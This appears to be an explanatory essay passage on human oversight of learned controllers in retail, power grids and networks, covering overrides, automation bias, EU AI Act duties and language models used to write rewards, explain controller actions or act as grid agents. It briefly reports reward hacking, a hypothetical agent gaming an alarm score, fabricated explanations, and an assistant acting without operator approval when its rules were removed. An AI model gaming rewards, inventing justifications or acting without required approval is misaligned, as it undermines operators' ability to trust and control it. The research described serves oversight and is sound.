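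Removing overrides altogether may also do harm, because people who distrust a system tend to avoid it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, gave people forecasting tasks with rewards for accuracy and let them use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast more accurately as a result.

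This is consistent with the car-parts experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared an adjustable algorithm with one that people often refused to use, while Kesavan and Kushwaha compared the merchants' decisions with the tool's. A company could use both results by letting buyers change any order by up to 10% and asking for a reason for larger changes. Larger changes have to be possible because a buyer may have important news, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

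### When a person knows more than the controller

Alibaba went further and made its algorithms' orders final in a trial that ran from August 2020 to November 2021. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that the algorithms were best at managing slow-selling products, which took up a lot of buyers' time. During the pandemic, human buyers placed larger orders but still ran out of stock more often. Large orders took longer to arrive when every retailer was placing them, and the algorithms allowed for this delay better than the buyers did.

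People still had an advantage when suppliers gave them inside information, or when they had to coordinate a promotion with the marketing department. But such an advantage can disappear. The newer policy takes upcoming promotions as an input, so a buyer who raises an order because of a promotion may now be counting it twice. Alibaba also aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks, so buyers who have learned its weaknesses may soon be correcting errors it no longer makes.

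People can also recognise an absurd decision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each. Any shop assistant would have caught these errors, but so would a program that enforces minimum and maximum prices. Human judgement is most valuable when the controller's inputs lack the relevant fact and no simple limit would catch the error.

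### Learning from overrides

A controller trained to copy the people who correct it can't reproduce decisions that depend on information it lacks. Suppose its inputs look identical in 100 weeks, and the buyer orders 80 units in 90 of them. In the other ten, a supplier has warned the buyer of a coming shortage, and the buyer orders 200. A controller trained to minimise its squared error would order the average, 92, every week, which is too many in ordinary weeks and far too few before a shortage. It would also copy the buyer's mistakes, including panic buying.

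A useful log would record what the controller observed and proposed, what the person did instead and why, and what happened as a result. If the same reason keeps appearing, engineers can look for data that would let the controller take it into account. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* argues that anyone who could predict when people are right could use those predictions to improve the algorithm.

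Overrides can also show that a cost setting in the ordering system is wrong. If buyers regularly raise orders from the 50th percentile of forecast demand to the 80th, they are acting as if a lost sale costs four times as much as an unsold unit. The company can compare that ratio with its profit margins and storage costs to find out whether the setting or the buyers' judgement is wrong.

The next step is to compare the cost of the override with what the proposal would have cost. Suppose the controller proposes 80 units, a buyer orders 120, and customers want 90. With the newsvendor costs from earlier, the proposal would have lost ten sales at a cost of 40, while the override leaves 30 units unsold at a cost of 30, so the buyer was right to order more. If customers want only 70, the proposal would have cost 10 and the override costs 50.

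Reductions are harder to judge. If the buyer cuts an order from 80 to 60 and all 60 sell, the records don't show how many of the other 20 would have sold. The company therefore can't tell whether the cut was too cautious unless it can estimate the missing demand from something like page views. Replaying history also fails when the decision changes what happens next, as when a large order takes longer to arrive or a Lyft match moves a driver across the city.

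A company can avoid both problems by keeping the controller's decision in a random tenth of the cases where someone wants to override it. Engineers can then train on whichever decision produced the better result, or train a separate model to predict when an override is likely to help. They would need to keep collecting such cases, because a system's advice changes what people decide. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, found that when a chain introduced restocking recommendations in some of its shops, those shops began reordering at higher stock levels. A company can ignore a random tenth of overrides when the worst result is unsold brake pads, but a grid control room could not do this with an overloaded line.

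## What can human operators do, and what does the law expect of them?

The table shows what a person can usefully do about a controller's decision in the time before it takes effect.

| Time available | What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Compare several plans and choose one | Planning tomorrow's grid layout |
| Minutes | Approve or reject a proposed action, or respond to a warning | Switching a power line |
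| Seconds | Watch the controller and take over if something looks wrong | Matching drivers with passengers |
| Less than a second | Set limits in advance and review the logs afterwards | Setting a sending rate on a network |

Staff don't always take the most active role that time allows. Two European grid operators introduced decision tools in their control rooms. One left the decisions to staff, while the other ended up automating them.

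### Choosing among plans at TenneT

Every evening, staff at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT check whether any lines are forecast to be overloaded the next day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program that helps staff relieve overloads by changing the connections at nine substations. Staff can wait about an hour for an answer, so the program has time to calculate the power flows for every relevant layout, including the flows that would result if a component failed. The program uses search and optimisation instead of a learned policy, but a learned controller could present its proposals in the same way.

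No single plan is best, because the goals conflict. One plan may reduce line loadings the most but need frequent switching, while another leaves the lines slightly more loaded but needs only one change. The program draws many random sets of weights for these goals, finds the best plans for each set, groups similar plans together and keeps 20 to 30 distinct ones. TenneT's staff may have information that the program lacks, and they can see what each trade-off leads to before they choose, unlike someone who sets the weights of a reward before training.

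Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. They argue that staff are less likely to trust the tool too much or too little if it gives them evidence for and against several options, because a person who receives a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. The argument is plausible, but they report no measurements of how staff behaved, and Viebahn helped write both papers.

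Offering more choices also makes more work for staff, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. A new set of plans every day could overwhelm them. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which it updates about once a month after discussing new plans with staff. The program still checks the shortlisted plans against each day's forecasts. Simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%, though a fixed list may leave out the best plan for an unusual day.

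Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, points out that GridOptions gives staff context and recommendations but still doesn't learn from their responses. Koster argues that good decisions under uncertainty need feedback in both directions.

### How Swissgrid's advice became an autopilot

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has to act much faster. When generation and demand don't match, it activates control energy, which means paying for extra generation or lower demand. *Optimizer Autopilot* says the company uses a manually activated reserve first and saves a faster, automatic one for critical situations. Staff rarely have time to work out the cheapest choice.

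Swissgrid first gave its operators an AI tool that recommended what control energy to activate. They were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help in the control centre, which increased use, and then turned the tool into an autopilot. The autopilot forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them itself. A joint team brought it into operation between January and May 2025. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the results.

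As with Google's data-centre cooling, automation saves staff the work of applying recommendations but removes their check before each action. If staff were too busy to apply the recommendations, they may also be too busy to examine the autopilot's decisions closely.

Swissgrid's account of the project does not mention limits on what the autopilot may activate, conditions for returning control to staff, or how often staff have found mistakes. Such limits and conditions may well exist, since a public article would not necessarily list them. The account describes forecasting and cost optimisation but not reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that a policy learned by trial and error is balancing the Swiss grid. Balancing the grid is also probably more forgiving than switching lines, because the automatic reserve can make up some of the difference if the autopilot activates too little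 energy.

### Warnings within an attention budget

An operator who can't check every decision could rely on the controller to ask for help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in one of RTE's grid competitions, which attracted 100 participants. Each agent ran a simulated grid and could send an alarm when it expected to lose control, naming which of three regions was in trouble.

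An agent could easily catch every failure by warning constantly, so the organisers gave each agent a limited budget of the operator's attention. Each alarm used one unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day and could never exceed three, so an agent that sent three alarms in quick succession had to wait 16 hours to send another.

If a blackout followed, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. Marot and colleagues considered anything later too late for a person to study the problem, and anything earlier too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. The scores they report fit this formula:

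score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − lead time) / 25)²) × region factor

(The formula printed in the paper lacks the square, but the reported scores match only if it is included.) The region factor is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. An agent that warns the operator 20 minutes before a blackout is 15 minutes from the ideal time, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.36) = 64 for the right region and about 43 for a wrong one. An agent scored 100 if there was no blackout and −200 if a blackout occurred without a valid warning.

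An agent that gave a perfect warning of a blackout and then deliberately caused it would also score 100 on the alarm measure. But the alarm score made up only 30% of the total. The other 70% depended on operating costs, which gave agents a reason to keep the grid running. Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate failures in the weeks when the two best agents lost control and found none.

The final test covered 24 simulated weeks, with an opponent that cut a line about once a day.

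| Result | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks that ended in a blackout | 8 | 8 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 | 4 |
| Average alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Six of the seven invalid warnings came only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had cut an important line. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right region, but nine cases are too few to show that the agents did worse than guessing.

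At 0.63 alarms a day, the winner would have sent roughly 80 alarms during the test and given valid warnings of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable responses to real danger that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

The winner probably did better because it looked ahead. It searched for sequences of up to four actions that would remove an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and used up its budget faster.

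A more capable agent can be harder to predict. Marot and colleagues gave the same simple alarm rule to an agent that never acted and to one that used simulation to search for remedies. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the inactive agent, but in only 10 for the active one. After they improved the rule by having it simulate possible line failures, the figures rose to 21 and 13. An overload on a damaged grid nearly always leads to a blackout if nobody responds, but an active agent may fix it and later fail for a more complicated reason.

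No human operators took part in the competition. The attention budget is a model of what people can handle, and the test doesn't show whether they would understand an alarm or find a solution within 35 minutes.

### When people trust a system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these volunteers were more likely to miss it than those who watched the instruments without an aid. The volunteers with the aid also followed some of its wrong advice, even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

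Experienced staff may learn where a tool is weak. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed air traffic controllers in two British operations rooms and talked to 12 of them. The controllers use software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. One said that at least half of the conflicts the software flagged for a climbing aircraft were never real, and that controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another thought that about 90% of what a tool did was right and knew from experience when to be cautious. Colleagues also share tips, and teams vary in how they use the same tools.

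Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as people know when to doubt it. Their study is good evidence of how controllers think about their tools, but it didn't measure how often the controllers were right to ignore an alert.

Operators also need to see many mistakes to build this kind of knowledge. They get constant practice from a tool that gives false alerts every day, but almost none from a grid controller that fails dangerously once in three years. They could practise in a simulator on failures that engineers have already found, but that would not prepare them for other kinds of failure.

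### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, places its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight as it has stood since July 2026. A provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

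- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they don't require a person to approve every action. Providers can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. A controller that acts in milliseconds could therefore comply through automatic limits and monitoring, provided people can still intervene.

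The requirement for a safe state matters more for a power grid than for most software, because doing nothing can be dangerous on a grid. A stop button on a grid controller would therefore have to hand control to a fallback controller or a prepared human operator.

The rule on automation bias is weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making people aware of the bias is enough, since a system's design and working conditions also cause it. A warning in a manual won't help much if an operator has ten seconds to check each of several hundred proposals. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI.

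### Which controllers count as high-risk?

The Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. In the preamble, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples.

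| System | High-risk in the draft? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic it observes | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Detects grid anomalies for a person to check | No | It only adds to the person's information |
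| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |
| Optimises a digital network for customers' needs | No | It only improves service |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, because both systems examine data from a running grid and inform a person. The imbalance forecast is also surprising, because the Commission accepts that errors in it could affect grid stability and lead to supply problems. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the draft as a narrow gateway to high-risk status.

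The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, with no bearing on safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its developer presents it as an optimiser.

A learned controller that opens and closes power lines would probably qualify, because a serious mistake could black out hospitals. A grid operator might reply that separate protection equipment would prevent the harm, and the Commission's examples give some weight to independent safety systems. An autopilot like Swissgrid's is harder to classify, because its forecasts resemble the Commission's low-risk example but it also acts on them. (Switzerland is outside the EU, but an EU operator could build something similar.) Video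 players, warehouse ordering systems and congestion controllers such as Sage would mostly fall outside this category.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026. The July law moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers can also keep selling units of the same model if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether routine retraining, which changes a controller's weights but not its structure, would count as a design change.

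Companies also have few official standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

### The Digital Services Act and recommenders

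Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers the recommenders that choose what people see online. Article 27 requires most platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests.

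These very large platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services, including their recommenders, create serious risks, for example to elections, children or mental health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it.

This approach suits gradual harm better than a duty to oversee individual decisions does, because it concerns the effects of the whole system. But a risk assessment depends on good evidence, and the feed without profiling can't replace a randomly assigned long-term holdout as a source of it. People choose that feed for themselves, so they may differ from other users in many ways.

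### Guidance for grids and industrial equipment

The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require transmission operators to staff their real-time control positions with NERC-certified people. Transmission operators must also have someone assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and must act to keep it reliable. These duties apply whatever software the control room uses, so a company could not excuse a failure to act by saying that its controller had recommended doing nothing. But the certificate tests knowledge of grid operation, so a person can hold it without knowing anything about a particular learned controller.

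In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the task, and set up governance and testing. They also recommend building in oversight and fail-safes, so that people stay involved in important decisions and equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails. They warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to take over.

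The guidance is voluntary, but it has two advantages over the AI Act for a grid company planning a learned controller. It applies whether or not the controller counts as high-risk, and the company can follow it now.

### Can anyone understand a controller that gives no reasons?

Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, which is less demanding than knowing the reason for each decision. Tests can provide much of this understanding. For example, an engineer can learn that Sage recovers slowly after a sharp drop in bandwidth without knowing which weights in its network cause this. The literal meaning of an output such as "open line 12" is also clear.

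Manheim and Homewood set a higher standard, arguing that overseers generally need to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its design, how its parts interact and how it responds to different kinds of change. Instruments can help, just as a driver can judge speed better from a speedometer than from the view through the windscreen. They point out that reviewing logs is useful only if the reviewers can work out what happened.

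Most utilities could not establish what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, according to an expert whom Wilden quoted in October 2026. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. Each of the three problems needs a different solution.

Good records can show what a controller read and did. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists record-keeping among the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. At 4 bytes per number, a grid controller that reads 5,000 numbers every five minutes would produce about 6 megabytes of records a day. Sage reads 69 numbers but makes 100 decisions a second, so a full record would take about 2.4 gigabytes a day for each connection. A network company might keep full records only for unusual periods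 and a random sample of normal ones.

To reproduce a decision exactly, engineers also need the version of the network that was running, anything it had stored from earlier steps, and any random number it used to choose an action. They should record the actions of shields and operators separately from the controller's, or a reviewer may blame the controller for a command it never gave.

It is harder to establish why the controller acted, because an explanation obtained by changing an input or building a surrogate decision tree may fit one decision but be wrong about the next.

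The organisation could test whether staff understand the controller by showing them recorded situations and asking them to predict what it did. The recordings should include rare and dangerous conditions, since on ordinary days staff could score well by always answering that the controller did nothing. If they can't predict when the controller will make a serious mistake, they are unlikely to know when to override it.

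## Can a language model speak for the controller?

A language model might help staff who can't predict a controller's mistakes. Researchers have tried using one in three ways: to turn people's instructions into a reward before training, to explain the controller's actions afterwards, or to replace the controller and do its work by calling simulation tools.

### How Eureka writes a reward

Most people write rewards by trial and error. In a survey cited by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% thought their rewards could be better. Eureka hands the job to a language model, GPT-4. It receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward, and then works in rounds:

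1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards as short programs.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A separate task score, which GPT-4 didn't write, measures how well each policy does the job.
4. A program reports how the task score and each part of the best reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses this report to write 16 new versions of the best reward.

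GPT-4 uses the report to decide what to change. For example, a penalty that stayed near zero throughout training probably had no effect. When the report left out the details about each part of the reward, the average result on one set of robot tasks fell by 28.6%. After five rounds, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

People can also write the feedback themselves. Ma and colleagues used such feedback to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait to the original Eureka runner's, although the new runner was a little slower.

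This is close to giving a controller instructions in words, but each new instruction requires more training. Five rounds of 16 candidates take up to 80 training runs. Controllers in the RL2Grid benchmark trained for up to 48 hours each, so 80 runs of that length would take 160 days on one machine.

A language model can also score a controller's actions instead of writing a reward function. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes the two methods, and Tu and colleagues used scores to train their grid controller. An engineer can read a reward function before training and notice a missing term, but has to check scores case by case. Tu and colleagues also reused each score until the next one, so one misjudgement could affect many training steps.

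### A reward for satellite routing

*LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated network of 140 satellites, where each satellite chooses which neighbour to send a packet to. One language-model agent summarises the network's performance, another designs a reward, and a third writes the code. If the design needs a measurement that the simulator doesn't provide, the third agent sends the design back.

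The third version of the reward beat one written by experts, but only in a test covering 0.2 seconds of simulated traffic. In a 12-second test, the best controller trained on a generated reward delivered 1,410 megabits per second, 3% less than the 1,452 delivered by the controller trained on the expert reward. Results varied by more than 130 megabits per second between runs, so the two may be equally good. A controller trained on a reward from a different language model had delivered the most data for most of training, but it delivered 9% less than the expert-reward controller in the longer test.

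Casas and colleagues say the method needs no manual reward design. However, their search stopped only when a reward beat the expert's result, so somebody still had to know what good performance looked like.

### When a generated reward is wrong

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports two common faults in rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt. Sometimes the model misunderstood what the simulator's variables meant. In other cases, bonuses for intermediate steps outweighed the reward for finishing. Suppose an agent gets 0.1 points for every step it holds a key and 1 point for reaching the exit. If it holds the key for 20 steps and then exits, it earns 3 points, but if it stands still with the key for 100 steps, it earns 10.

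In one simple game, agents succeeded 64% of the time without extra reward and only 38% of the time with the language model's first attempt at designing one. Revision helped a great deal on a harder puzzle, where agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra reward and 97.6% after the language model revised its reward using training results. But much of that gain came from the revision prompt's warnings about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added the same warnings to the prompt for the first attempt, revision had no statistically clear advantage in any of six comparisons. Engineers should therefore include such warnings from the start.

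A generated reward can also score well on the chosen measure and still produce bad behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared Eureka with several successors. In one task, a simulated care robot scratched a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The benchmark's score was at fault, so a better reward writer would only have raised that score more efficiently.

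Watching the robot is an unreliable way to catch this. When two of the researchers rated task completion from videos of the trained policies, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 on care tasks, where success depends on forces that nobody can see.

### How a second model explains an action

A language model that explains a controller's action did not choose that action, so it needs evidence about how the controller works. Logs can show what the controller observed and did, and a simulation can show what it would have done with different readings. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a decision tree trained to imitate the controller. A program finds the path that the current readings take through the tree, and the language model puts that path into words.

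Suppose the path for a grid controller is "line 12 is above 95% of its limit; line 7 is in service; open line 7". A language model could report this correctly and then add that the controller was protecting a hospital. The path includes nothing about a hospital, but an operator who sees only the explanation cannot know that. The explanation will also be wrong if the tree differs from the controller at this point.

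*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations built from a decision tree helped both people and language models predict what an agent would do. But how helpful people found an explanation generally did not correlate with whether it contained invented details. A company that only asked its staff whether the explanations were useful could easily miss those details.

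### Testing an explanation against the controller

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish stories that merely rationalise an action from testable explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether a language model's explanations of its own answers are faithful by checking whether they help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Engineers can apply the same test to a controller, because they can change its inputs and run it again.

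Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested language models' explanations of three policies that play Crafter, a survival game. They had trained one policy to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Language models answered 41 questions about the policies, such as why one made a pickaxe instead of a sword. A separate language model read each answer and wrote five predictions, each with a change to the game and the action the policy should then take. A program made each change, ran the policy and counted the correct predictions.

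| Source of the explanation | Share of predictions that were correct | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of standard explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model using explanation tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its draft on the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model on its own wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but 86% of the predictions drawn from them were wrong. Asking it to reconsider its draft made almost no difference. The method in the last row splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the game and running the policy. It then removes or rewrites any claim that fails.

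Even with this check, more than half the predictions were wrong. The score doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true, because the predictions differed between explanations and some were harder than others. The method also has an advantage in this comparison, since it checks its drafts with the same kind of experiment used for scoring.

Kim and colleagues warn that a language model can do well on familiar tasks by guessing what any sensible system would do. For example, the explanation that Pensieve picks the highest bitrate the connection can sustain would sound right and often predict its choices correctly, but it would miss the two bitrates Pensieve avoids. A good test therefore has to include situations where the controller behaves oddly.

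In the grid example, an engineer could test the claim about line 12 by lowering demand in a simulator until that line is only 70% loaded. The simulator keeps the readings consistent with one another. If the controller still opens line 7, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### Grid-Agent's trial runs on a copy

A language model can also plan the actions itself. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes overloads and voltage problems from a simulated grid. One program lists the problems, and a language model plans a series of actions, preferring switching, then batteries, then cuts to customers' demand. Another program carries out the plan in a sandbox, a separate copy of the grid model, and a validator recalculates the power flows.

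Suppose a power line is at 104% of its limit. In a simulated copy of the grid, a plan to open a switch brings the line down to 97% but pushes a nearby voltage too low. The validator rejects the plan, restores the copy to its earlier state and requests another plan. This rollback is possible because the plan has not been carried out on the real grid. If the copy is inaccurate, an approved plan could still cut off customers, and restoring the copy would not restore their power.

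Four of the six language models tested solved every problem, on grids of up to 69 buses. The two smallest solved 63% and 44%. The fastest took less than 6 seconds on average, and the largest took more than 16. Zhang and colleagues call the work exploratory and did not compare it with standard optimisation software, so the results don't show that a language model does better than existing tools. The system could also choose where to place batteries, which a control room can't do during an emergency. The system writes a readable summary of each solution, but they did not test whether the summaries were faithful.

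Feedback from the simulator seems essential. In tests reported in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a language model given one attempt to repair a faulty grid fixed none of the cases in two groups and 23% in a third. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) also relies on outside checks. It trains a language model to propose plans that existing grid software can verify.

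### A control-room assistant with fixed rules

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, give the language model a much smaller job. Their assistant answers questions about a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses from nine approved tools, and ordinary software enforces four rules that it can't bypass:

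- Only approved tools can run.
- Each request has a limited number of steps.
- Certain actions need an operator's approval.
- The software inserts every number in an answer directly from the tools' results.

The team compared the full assistant with a version without the rules and one that replaced the language model with a simple program for choosing tools.

| Result | Full assistant | No rules | No language model |
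|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers with every number supported by evidence | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Routine tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the rules, the assistant acted without permission in all 45 runs that required approval. The rules also held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. This is strong evidence for the software, but the actions that needed approval were only outage simulations and forecasts, and the assistant could not switch any real equipment.

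The rules guarantee where a number came from, but not that it is the number the user asked for. In a larger set of tests, the assistant chose the wrong tool or settings in 11 of 310 routine requests. Once, it gave a forecast of generation when the user had asked about demand. The answer named its source, but a busy operator might not notice the mismatch. In three other runs, the assistant asked for approval to simulate the loss of one line when the request had named two. Approval prevents that kind of mistake only if the person reads the proposal carefully.

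No operators took part in these tests. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study whether staff notice such mistakes and whether the assistant saves them time. One request replaces five to eight steps on the existing dashboard, which suggests the assistant could save time.

### Designs without measured results

In France, RTE is working on agents for grid studies, in which engineers test how the network would cope with events such as the loss of a line. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a design in which one agent proposes a plan, an engineer approves it and other agents run the simulations. In preliminary tests, the agents completed a multi-step study, including on grids as large as RTE's own, but the team has not yet measured how often they succeed.

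The software can save a study as an ordinary program that an engineer could inspect and rerun without the language model. The program is a better record than a written summary because rerunning it shows whether it produces the reported results. However, the software leaves out lines that are within their limits so that the results fit into the language model's input. An engineer looking for a line close to its limit would have to request the full results.

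*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's designs for a control-room assistant and a tool that interprets alarms, but reports no test results. The alarm tool runs on the utility's own computers. The obstacles to wider use that Choi lists include the ban on cloud services and the shortage of training data, which confidentiality agreements protect.

### Too slow for a network connection

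The Greek assistant took about 2 seconds to answer one user, and its rules accounted for 12 milliseconds of that. With eight users sharing one graphics processor, the typical wait rose to about 7 seconds. Either delay is acceptable when a grid operator has five minutes to decide, but Sage makes 200 decisions in 2 seconds, about the time the assistant takes to answer one user.

*CCA Reimagined* (2026) tested a language model as a congestion controller on an emulated network. The model made reasonable decisions when given recent measurements and suitable instructions, but it needed a separate rule for when to run. A rule based on delay was too cautious about running it, and one based on packet acknowledgements worked better but needed careful tuning. Connections run by the language model shared bandwidth fairly with one another but got less than those run by conventional algorithms, which increased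 their sending rates more aggressively. For now, a language model is more useful to a network engineer for writing a reward function before training or examining the logs after a failure than for controlling congestion itself.
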